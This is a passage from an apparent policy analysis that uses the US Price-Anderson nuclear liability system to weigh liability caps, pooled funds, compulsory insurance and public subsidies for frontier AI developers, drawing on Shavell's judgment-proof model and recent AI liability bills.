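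If a court finds that claims may exceed the liability limit, total payments above 15 percent of the limit, about $2.4 billion, require its approval. The court then needs a plan that sets priorities among claimants and allows for illnesses that have not yet appeared, so that early claimants don't use up money that later patients will need.

**Default.** If owners fail to pay, ANI advances up to $30 million for one accident, little more than one reactor's annual payment. Beyond that, the NRC can pay the premium itself and recover it from the owner. Its payment creates a lien (a legal claim) on all the owner's property. If the NRC finds that the owner can afford to repay but the owner does not do so within 120 days, the agency moves to suspend the reactor's licence for 30 days and can later terminate it.

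Owners also have to give the NRC evidence every year that they could pay the premiums. They can provide a bond, a letter of credit or government securities in escrow, or submit a certified financial statement showing enough spare cash. The statement is fairly weak security because it describes a normal year. After a serious accident, regulators might shut down similar reactors, and their owners would lose income just as the premiums fell due.

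A faster schedule would put more financial strain on the owners. In 1976 Professor Melicher of the University of Colorado devised a method for estimating what they could afford from their earnings and cash flow, and reports for the NRC have updated it several times. The draft Hanson approved includes the 2020 update, which found that the selected companies could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. Above $50 million, small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

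The present limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range. Raising it to $50 million would bring in $4.75 billion a year and shorten a full call to a little over three years, but it would also increase the risk of default. The NRC can already charge less for a time if the bill would cause undue hardship to a company with several reactors or to its customers. The company must pay the difference later, with interest.

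Several releases at once would be much harder to pay for. For an American accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, the Congressional Research Service puts the combined liability limit at $47.8 billion. If each release counted as a separate accident, operators could owe about $74 million a year for every reactor in the country, well above the range the 2020 analysis found affordable. The NRC may reduce the yearly amount in such a case, but victims would then wait even longer for compensation unless Congress advanced the money.

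Retrospective premiums also work better with many payers. If the premium for one of 95 reactors goes unpaid, the second layer loses about 1 percent of its money. If six frontier developers each promised $2.5 billion toward a $15 billion fund, one bankruptcy would remove a sixth of the total. The developer whose model caused the catastrophe might well be the one to go bankrupt. An AI fund that relied on promises would therefore need stronger security for each one than a financial statement.

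### How the federal layer disappeared

In 1965 Congress decided that each additional dollar of private insurance would replace a dollar of the federal indemnity. When insurers raised their limit from $60 million to $74 million the next year, the government's share fell from $500 million to $486 million and the total stayed at $560 million. Ten years after that decision, Congress added the retrospective premium, at up to $5 million per reactor, and the federal share shrank further with every new plant. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, and industry money covered the whole amount:

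80 × $5 million + $160 million = $560 million

Inflation had made it much easier for the industry to take over the $560 million commitment, which was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars when Congress passed the Act but only $1.5 billion by 1982. Congress restored the value in 1988 by raising the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor, a compromise between giving victims more and not overburdening the utilities.

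| Year | Operator's insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Total | Total in 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million | $5.0 billion |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | none | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | none | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion |

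The premium per reactor nearly kept up with inflation between 1988 and 2020, but the number of reactors fell, so the total lost about 16 percent of its real value. A fund built on retrospective premiums shrinks with its industry, even if the remaining plants are as dangerous as before.

For large reactors, no federal indemnity now supplements the industry's money, though people often assume it does. The indemnity applies only where the NRC requires less than $560 million of cover, and large reactors passed that level in 1982. The Congressional Research Service writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against damage awards above the liability limit, which is easy to misread as a promise of federal money. The limit protects owners because courts cannot make them pay more, but it provides no money for victims.

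For damage above the limit, victims have only a promise from Congress, which undertook in 1975 to review any such disaster and take whatever action it thought necessary. In 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" the goal. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess damage, at least one compensation plan and suggested sources of funding. Congress could tax the reactor owners, but the Act does not require this or name any other source, and a law passed in 1988 cannot force a future Congress to spend money.

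In 2024 Congress extended the Act for 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate, so the date matters mainly for new ones. According to *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC had recommended an extension of only 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor.

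Congress used the extensions of 1975, 1988 and 2005 to change what the industry owed. It can still amend the Act at any time, but it no longer faces a deadline, and the NRC's next full report is not due until 2061. For AI, a 40-year law without renewal would almost certainly be a mistake, because the technology and the list of leading companies change so fast.

### Reactors under 100 megawatts

The federal indemnity survives for reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. They do not take part in the retrospective premium. For most of them, a formula sets the required insurance at $185 per kilowatt of heat, multiplied by a population factor between 1 and 2. The result cannot be less than $4.5 million or more than $74 million. The factor depends on how many people live nearby, and it gives much less weight to distant towns. For a reactor that produces 200 megawatts of heat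 and has a factor of 1.4, the operator would need:

200,000 kilowatts × $185 × 1.4 = $51.8 million

The government would pay up to $500 million above that.

The 100-megawatt threshold applies to each reactor, not to the whole plant, so a larger plant can need less cover than a smaller one. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Together they could generate 462 megawatts, but one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover them all. TerraPower received a construction permit in March 2026 for a single 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, and would have to join the retrospective premium scheme once that reactor had its operating licence.

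Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on the same site count as one reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. Six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. If the industry moves to small reactors, the government could take back some of the risk it shed in 1982, and few new reactors would help cover the large plants' losses. The NRC has been studying higher cover for the smallest reactors.

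An AI law with a size threshold for each model would have a similar weakness. A developer could stay outside the fund by running several models just below the threshold. A threshold based on the developer's total computing power or revenue would be harder to avoid.

### The claims record

Insurers paid $71 million for Three Mile Island, roughly half of the $140 million they had available at the time. About $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Litigation continued until 2003.

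Price-Anderson does not cover cleanup of the plant itself, which cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for each site so that the owner can pay for a cleanup.

From 1957 to 2018, the insurers paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including Three Mile Island and some claims under policies that the Act does not require. Legal and other expenses took about $371 million of this, leaving roughly $151 million for claimants. Ten class actions cost almost $291 million to handle. ANI concludes that the courts, though expensive, expose claims that have no basis. But people harmed by radiation can also lose for lack of proof, and the totals do not show how many failed claims were of each kind.

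No accident has required a call on the second layer in the 50 years since Congress created it. This record is limited evidence of safety, because even if the chance of a call were 5.8 percent every year, there would still be a 1-in-20 chance of going 50 years without one. The record alone makes it unlikely that calls would come every few years, but it is compatible with one every two decades or so. Showing that calls are rarer than that requires engineering studies.

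There is even less evidence about whether the money would arrive. For the draft Hanson approved, the NRC compiled reactor owners' estimates of the offsite economic cost of their most severe accidents, which ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. Even the lowest estimate is about 85 times the bill for Three Mile Island, and every reactor owner in the country would need to pay into a third year to cover it. Three Mile Island showed that a pool can get cash to evacuees quickly and still raise its limit afterwards. No accident has yet made dozens of utilities pay year after year for damage from someone else's plant, or led Congress to vote to advance the money.

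## Setting the liability cap

Price-Anderson caps liability for a large reactor at the amount of money the industry must provide, now about $16.3 billion. An AI statute could set the liability cap and the required funding separately. It could require developers to secure a fixed sum and still make them liable for much more, or for everything they own.

### The arguments for a cap

Insurers need to know the most they could lose before they sell a policy. Trout adds that premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive without a liability cap. But an insurer can limit its own losses in the policy, as motor insurers do for drivers who may owe far more. The 1957 Act set the cap far above what the pools' policies covered. The insurers' concern is a good reason to limit the cover that developers must buy, but not to free them from liability above that limit.

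Trout argues that insolvency already limits liability, since no firm can pay more than it owns. A legislature can improve on that limit, in this view, by setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to carry insurance. This works only if the cap is that high. If a developer owns $100 billion and the cap is $16 billion, the cap protects $84 billion that victims of a larger accident could otherwise have claimed.

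AI developers are building without a liability cap, which weakens the argument utilities made in 1957 that useful activity would stop without one. OpenAI alone spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Investors may be assuming, however, that no court will hold a developer liable for a catastrophe. Strict and exclusive liability would make such a judgment much more likely, and investors might then withdraw some of their money.

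Some AI projects should not go ahead. Suppose a project would earn $5 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so the public would be better off without it. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it goes ahead. Trout argues that keeping premiums affordable is justified because AI may bring the public large benefits that developers cannot charge for. That argument supports a subsidy, which a government could pay openly without reducing what a developer owes after an accident.

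*Catastrophic Liability* suggests that offering a liability cap like the American one as a reward could persuade AI developers to adopt demanding safety and documentation standards voluntarily. This could work where a regulator can specify in advance what a careful developer does. But standards for such a new technology will omit many precautions, and a developer would have less reason to pay for those once it was certified.

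### The judgment-proof model

The economist Steven Shavell worked out how limited assets affect safety. His example in Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is a utility with $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The model needs only a few quantities:

- *x* is what the firm spends on care
- *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises
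- *L* is the loss the accident would cause
- *A* is the firm's assets
- *C* is the liability cap

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, the firm instead minimises:

*x + p(x) × min(L, A, C)*

The last term is the smallest of the three amounts. Shavell's formula compares only the loss and the assets, but a statutory cap enters in the same way because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, damages equal the harm or the cap, whichever is smaller. The firm keeps spending on care until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. If it cannot lose the full *L*, it stops too early. The less it can lose, the less care it takes, and the more often it goes ahead with activities that do more harm than good.

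Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss. It lowers the probability by half a percentage point, so it is worth $5 billion to the public. Its value to the firm depends on how much the firm can lose:

| Most the firm can lose | Value of the precaution to the firm | Does the firm pay $1 billion for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion | $0.08 billion | no |
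| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | no |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | yes |

The break-even point is the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in probability:

$1 billion ÷ 0.005 = $200 billion

Reddy argues in a blog post on nuclear insurance that once a firm's exposure exceeds what it can pay, further spending on safety saves it nothing. This is true of precautions that only limit the damage. At a 1 percent risk, a backup system that reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save the public $7 billion on average, but it would save nothing for a firm that can lose only $100 billion, because either loss would ruin it. Precautions that make accidents less likely do save the firm money. The firm in the second row still gains $0.5 billion from the precaution, although that is too little to justify the cost.

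The economist T. Randolph Beard raised a different objection, that limited assets can make care cheaper. If an accident happens, the firm loses everything, so it would have lost the money it spent on the precaution anyway. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) accepts the point but notes that it matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the chance of an accident after the firm takes the precaution is 0.5 percent, so the precaution's effective cost falls only from $1 billion to $995 million.

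The liability rule matters more. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, so the precaution removes its whole expected liability instead of half of it. If courts would treat omitting the $1 billion precaution as negligent, the firm breaks even at $100 billion of exposure:

$1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion

For this reason, Shavell concludes that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions a careful firm would take, and for frontier AI they often will not know. But a statute could combine the two rules by making developers strictly liable up to the cap and removing the cap for a developer that ignored a precaution already standard in the industry.

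### What compulsory insurance adds

A liability cap below a developer's assets weakens its incentive to prevent harm. Raising the cap above those assets does not strengthen the incentive by itself, because the developer still cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance can strengthen it by making the developer pay in advance, through premiums, for part of the harm it could not afford to compensate afterwards.

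Suppose the developer with $100 billion must also carry $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly its expected loss. The precaution cuts the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. It also reduces the developer's expected loss of its own money by about $0.5 billion, so the developer now pays for the precaution.

This depends on whether the insurer can see the precaution. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the precaution again saves only about $0.5 billion, and the developer skips it. Its incentive is slightly weaker than before, because it has spent money on the premium and has less left to lose. In his 1986 paper, Shavell points out that an insurer may find it easy to verify a safety device but hard to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators. An AI insurer could likewise check that a test network has no connection to the internet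 but would struggle to judge whether managers listen to the people who run the tests.

When insurers cannot observe how much care firms take, Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may work better than an insurance requirement, because it keeps out firms with little to lose and does not weaken the other firms' incentive to take care. But it also excludes small firms with worthwhile projects. An insurance requirement could also exclude those that cannot afford the premium, but Shavell thinks this matters less for businesses than for individuals because businesses can borrow against future profits.

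Some evidence suggests that the model describes real firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research by Judson Boomhower on what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds or carry insurance against environmental damage. Small producers polluted less and produced less afterwards. This supports both of the model's predictions, but only for small firms and fairly common accidents. Nobody has observed how a very large company responds to a remote chance of a trillion-dollar judgment.

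Insurers also could not supply $200 billion. According to the same article, the most coverage one company can buy commercially is about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for unexpected losses of every kind, so the policy in the example would commit almost a fifth of it to one developer. A high cap would have to rely mainly on developers' own assets, guarantees from other developers, or public money.

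### A nuclear-sized cap in 2026

In the 2025 article, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt AI developers. Trout thought this very unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the startups probably could not have paid. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, might have survived by raising more capital, if the accident had not scared investors away.

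The sums have since grown. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at about that valuation in September, up from $852 billion in March. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Investors had valued the whole company at less than that in early 2025.

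A cap of $16.3 billion would be about 1.2 percent of OpenAI's proposed valuation, or three months of Anthropic's revenue. Victims of the trillion-dollar accident in the example would receive less than 2 cents per dollar of damage, while the developer might remain one of the most valuable companies in the world. The 1957 cap limited claims that could have exceeded everything a utility owned, but a cap of this size would make the largest AI developers judgment-proof by shielding assets that could otherwise pay claims.

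Much of OpenAI's valuation reflects software, expected growth and staff who can leave, and a catastrophe could destroy most of that value before victims collected anything. Shareholders would still have a reason to be careful, because they would bear that loss. Even with a low liability cap, they might lose a great deal if customers left or regulators shut the company down, so the cap would remove only part of their reason to be careful. How much remains depends on whether the public can trace the catastrophe to the developer.

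Trout had expected limited assets to be the industry's main problem, but he now gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, and both sums are now small beside OpenAI's valuation. It still weakens the case for relying on liability alone, but it doesn't support a low cap, which would remove one of the few financial pressures on companies to be careful.

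### Would a cap above $200 billion add any care?

In his 2024 paper, Trout argued that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion (a figure he did not derive) would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He reasoned that spending on safety against very rare disasters hardly increases when the stakes are higher.

The worked example happens to agree with him, because the developer already pays for the $1 billion precaution at $200 billion of exposure. But suppose a second precaution costs $2 billion and halves the remaining risk, from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent. It is worth $2.5 billion to the public, and the developer breaks even at:

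$2 billion ÷ 0.0025 = $800 billion

A $200 billion cap would therefore stop the developer from taking a precaution that is worth its cost. It would also make the backup system worthless to the developer, since the developer would pay $200 billion whether an accident caused $300 billion or $1 trillion in damage. Trout's claim holds only if $200 billion of exposure is enough to make developers take every worthwhile precaution. Nobody has listed those precautions for AI, and they probably include expensive ones, such as delaying a model for months of further tests.

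Care and activity are also hard to separate when a developer delays a release. The delay reduces activity, but it may also be the best precaution available. If higher liability exposure makes the developer cancel a project whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, the drop in activity is desirable.

Trout has a stronger case where the law requires developers to insure the whole amount. As he notes, insurers charge extra for uncertainty. For an unprecedented risk, they might charge several times the expected loss. At a 1 percent risk, $1 trillion of cover would cost $10 billion if the premium equaled the expected loss and $30 billion if it were three times as high. Such a premium could stop projects that do more good than harm. This is a good reason to keep compulsory insurance well below $1 trillion, but it does not justify a $200 billion limit on the liability of a company with $1 trillion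 of its own to lose.

The growth in valuations is also a reason not to write a fixed dollar amount into the law. A cap of $400 billion would have been above OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 but less than half of it a year later. To keep the cap above developers' ability to pay, a statute would have to tie it to each company's size and update it every year.

### Unlimited liability with compulsory security

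A legislature can avoid this problem by setting no cap. Germany, Japan and Switzerland make nuclear operators liable without limit but require them to hold insurance or other financial security for only a fixed sum. That sum was about €2.5 billion in Germany while its reactors ran, and is ¥120 billion in Japan and a little over €1 billion in Switzerland. Insurers know the most they can lose, and the operator must pay for any further damage from its other assets.

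These laws also provide evidence on whether activity would stop without a cap. Japan had more than 50 reactors before the Fukushima accident, all under unlimited liability, so the absence of a cap did not prevent companies from building. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Japanese law also provided for state help if an operator could not pay, and utilities may have counted on it.

Unlimited liability gives victims a claim that may be worth much less than the damage. The financial security Japan required came to less than 1 percent of the damage from Fukushima, and the operator could not pay the rest without the state. The American system spreads the bill among dozens of reactor owners, but provides at most $16.3 billion. It would probably protect victims better than unlimited liability in a $10 billion accident, but worse in a $50 billion accident at a plant whose owner had $40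 billion of its own.

An AI statute could combine pooled financial security with unlimited liability. Developers would jointly provide perhaps $20 billion in security, which victims could claim quickly, and the developer that caused the accident would owe all damages above that amount. Unlike a nuclear-style liability cap, this would keep shareholders' whole investment at risk while still limiting insurers' losses.

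A developer could undermine unlimited liability by moving its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. In his 1986 paper, Shavell suggests extending liability to others who can control the risky firm and have money of their own, such as a parent company. An AI statute with unlimited liability would need such a rule from the start. The rule should probably also cover a large investor with enough control to demand safety measures, but not ordinary shareholders, who could do little except sell their shares.

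### Liability shields without a fund

Some legislators have proposed to limit developers' liability without asking for a fund in return. The *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate that June, would "establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers" when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use AI in serving their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and the specification for its behaviour, and keep both up to date. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*. Particle.news, in *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, lists recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud among the exceptions to this immunity.

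Senator Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that the RISE Act provides "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals must still check what the AI produces. Holding the professional responsible makes some sense when a lawyer files an invented citation, but less when thousands of engineers could not reasonably have detected an error, because it leaves liability with the people least able to prevent the harm. The bill had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed it as still in committee in June.

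An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability if its model cost more than $100 million to train and contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. According to a WIRED report that SoylentNews reposted in April 2026, the developer would lose this protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, or had failed to publish its safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project saw no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. Wisor gave the bill little chance of passing.

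The threshold would create a perverse incentive. A developer that is careless but not reckless may owe $900 million if its model causes $900 million of property damage, but nothing if the damage is $1.1 billion. An emergency measure that reduced the damage from $2 billion to $900 million would increase the developer's bill by $900 million. Even a very low cap avoids this problem, because liability under a cap never falls as the harm grows.

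Under the Illinois bill, AI developers would publish reports in return for protection from liability. Reactor owners gave much more for their protection, including a promise to pay for damage from each other's plants. If legislators grant immunity first, they will have little left to offer developers in return for paying into a fund.

The more recent proposals in Washington would mostly expand liability. Several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 7 October 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These proposals would help victims win judgments, but victims can collect only what the developer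 can pay, so the proposals would still need to be backed by compulsory financial security.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The duty of care would give victims a federal standard to cite. But if the final text also displaced claims under ordinary state law, victims could lose the strict liability that some states might otherwise adopt and have to prove that the developer was careless.

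## Estimating the public subsidy

The liability cap is worth money to a reactor's owner every year, whether or not an accident happens, because without it the owner would have to buy more insurance or put its own assets at risk. The yearly value of this implicit subsidy is:

*S = p × (L − C) + r*

- *p* is the probability of a catastrophic accident in a year
- *L* is the loss to expect if one happens
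- *C* is the liability cap
- *r* is the extra amount a private insurer would charge for uncertainty

An explicit subsidy would be a federal payment or guarantee. Large reactors have had no federal indemnity since 1982, so their subsidy is entirely implicit.

### A hundredfold range

Suppose an American accident causes $200 billion of damage, about as much as Fukushima. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the industry would not have to pay the other $183.7 billion. Leaving out *r* for now, and assuming that a large reactor generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the subsidy would be:

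| Yearly probability per reactor | Subsidy per reactor-year | 94 reactors together | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.18 million | $17 million | 0.002 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8 million | $173 million | 0.02 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | $18 million | $1.7 billion | 0.2 cents |

If Congress doubled the cap, the subsidy would fall by only 9 percent. The size of the loss matters more. If the loss were $56.8 billion, the highest of the reactor owners' estimates, the subsidy would be 78 percent smaller than in the table, and at $6.05 billion, the lowest, it would be zero.

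The probability of such accidents is the hardest number to establish. America's 94 reactors would have to run for about 320 years without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 reactor-years. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 32,000 accident-free years.

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by working out which combinations of failures could damage a reactor's core. Arceneaux and colleagues give the probability of core damage as 0.05 over ten years. If this covers the whole American fleet, as it seems to, it comes to about one in 19,000 per reactor-year. But a core can melt without a large release, as at Three Mile Island. The subsidy would be about $1 million per reactor-year if one core-damage accident in ten caused $200 billion of damage, and about $100,000 if only one in a hundred did.

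The worldwide accident record suggests a higher subsidy. By 2011, reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had two catastrophic accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. One accident per 7,000 reactor-years would make the subsidy $26 million. American engineers can fairly object that Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building American reactors have, and that the NRC ordered safety improvements after Fukushima. But nobody can tell from experience whether those differences make an accident ten or a thousand times less likely.

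The insurer's extra charge could be larger than the expected loss itself. An insurer that promised $183.7 billion would need investors to put that much money at risk. Suppose they wanted an extra 2 percent a year, and a single fund covered all 94 reactors:

$183.7 billion × 0.02 ÷ 94 ≈ $39 million per reactor-year

At a probability of one in 100,000, the charge is 21 times the expected loss. A government can avoid most of this cost because it can borrow after an accident instead of holding capital in advance. The charge therefore measures the protection's value to the industry better than its cost to the public.

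### The published estimates

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the missing premium from the premiums that operators already paid. They had two pieces of information: the price of the first $160 million of insurance, and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. To connect them, they assumed that the yearly chance of damage above *q* million dollars follows a log-logistic curve:

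*P(damage > q) = 1 ÷ (1 + eᵃqᵇ)*

They chose *a* and *b* to fit both pieces of information as closely as possible, then used the curve to estimate the damage above the cap. The estimate was $60 million per reactor-year under the old $560 million cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

In a comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policies and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. They explain in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that Dubin and Rothwell assumed the pool paid only for accidents whose total damage stayed below $160 million, when it pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The same premium therefore covers more risk than Dubin and Rothwell thought, which implies that insurers consider accidents less likely than the original estimates assumed. The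 corrected estimates of the subsidy are $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile with the probability they are based on. The NRC had put the chance of a loss of $10 billion or more at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. At that probability, the expected loss above the $560 million cap from a $10 billion accident is less than $8,000 per reactor-year. Nearly all of the $13.3 million must come from other parts of the loss curve, where nobody had any data.

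Heyes and Liston-Heyes's results for Canada, where liability stopped at C$75 million, raise the same doubt. With a worst-case loss of C$10 billion, changing the experts' probability of the worst accident from one in a million to one in 100,000 raises the estimated subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. In the simple formula, the subsidy would rise tenfold. The insurance premium seems to have determined the accident rate instead. Insurers expected to pay C$87,500 a year, equivalent to one full C$75 million claim about every 860 years. Applying that rate to a C$10 billion loss gives expected damage of C$11.7 million a year, close to the C$10.4 million and C$11.5 million they report.

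Heyes later warned against relying on either set of estimates, calling them "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed" in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). The method assumes that insurers know the true odds and price their policies accordingly. Heyes thought that nobody at the insurers knew the odds, and described the problem as "symmetric ignorance". His own guess was a subsidy of between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the low end would be $40 million a year for a large reactor, about 17 times his corrected estimate, so the guess mainly shows how little he trusted that estimate. An expert witness had already cited the earlier estimate, Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million, in a Canadian court case in the mid-1990s.

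The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated the subsidy from accident studies instead of insurance premiums. It took the probability of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a simulated release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. With liability capped at $10 billion, it put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year.

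That figure does not follow from the example the office gives, an accident that causes $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years:

$500 billion × 3 ÷ 100,000,000 = $15,000 a year

The published estimate is 40 times as large. Other accidents may account for the difference, but the office doesn't explain it. The office warns that the estimate is not precise, and adds that even a subsidy ten times the estimate would raise the cost of electricity from a new reactor by only 1 percent.

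| Estimate | Liability cap | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million |

The higher caps explain part of the decline down the table. Estimates for the same cap differ mostly because the economists turned sparse evidence into a probability in different ways. The Congressional Budget Office also left out the extra amount insurers charge for uncertainty, while the Canadian calculation assumed that 30 percent of a premium goes to overheads and profit, the usual share for ordinary insurance. A private insurer would probably want far more for a risk this large and uncertain.

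All of these estimates predate Fukushima. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, has since pointed out that even Japan's official cost estimate is more than 15 times the American industry's maximum payment. This is a good reason to doubt that the fund is large enough, but calculating a yearly subsidy also requires the probability of an accident. If the NRC's old figure of 8 in 10 million applied to a $200 billion accident, the subsidy would be only about $147,000 per reactor-year. An update that used Fukushima's cost but kept the old probabilities would ignore the possibility that such accidents could be more common than the studies had implied, which may be the more important lesson of Fukushima.

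### "Negligible cost to the public"

The NRC and the nuclear industry reply that taxpayers have paid almost nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues write that Price-Anderson has met its objectives at a "negligible cost to the public", because industry money has replaced the federal indemnity for large reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that the system has earned the government modest net revenue. In 2002, Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that electricity prices include the cost of Price-Anderson coverage, so it "is not a federal subsidy".

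Fertel may be right about the money paid so far, but his argument leaves out the subsidy operators receive by not having to buy more insurance. As Heyes puts it in *Regulation*, if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The lack of large payments so far is also weak evidence about the risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1983 that the liability limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy, according to a 1992 Department of Energy analysis that Heyes quotes.

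Rothwell, who had co-written the first estimate, made a better argument for the industry in 2002. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "Subsidy"* (Atomic Insights) quotes his conclusion that there had been "no direct subsidy". He reasoned that without the Act, a utility would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if damages exceeded its assets. Victims might then receive less than they would from a fund that every reactor owner has to support.

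This is a strong defence of the pool, but a subsidy remains. If a utility could pay $10 billion of a $200 billion loss before going bankrupt, $190 billion would be uncovered without Price-Anderson. The Act reduces this to $183.7 billion, which helps the victims, but the public still bears the risk of the remaining loss and the utility doesn't pay for it.

### Charging for the government's share

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or let a critical industry collapse. Taxpayers are therefore exposed even without a legal guarantee. A formal backstop at least lets the government charge for that exposure, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could also demand security measures and transparency in return.

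Whether this makes the industry safer depends on the charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares a well-designed programme to a Pigouvian tax, which makes a firm pay for the harm it imposes on others. It warns that a poorly designed one creates severe *moral hazard*, where firms take more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. Tran notes that few scholars want the state to underwrite such schemes entirely, except where the state is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

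The original Price-Anderson Act used an **indemnity fee** of $30 a year per megawatt of heat. A 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of federal cover:

$90,000 ÷ $500 million ≈ 1 in 5,600

The government would break even if each reactor caused a full loss once in 5,600 years, so the fee was probably reasonable for that layer. The fee did not cover damage above the cap. Trout points out that it also gave operators no reason to be more careful, because it depended only on the reactor's size.

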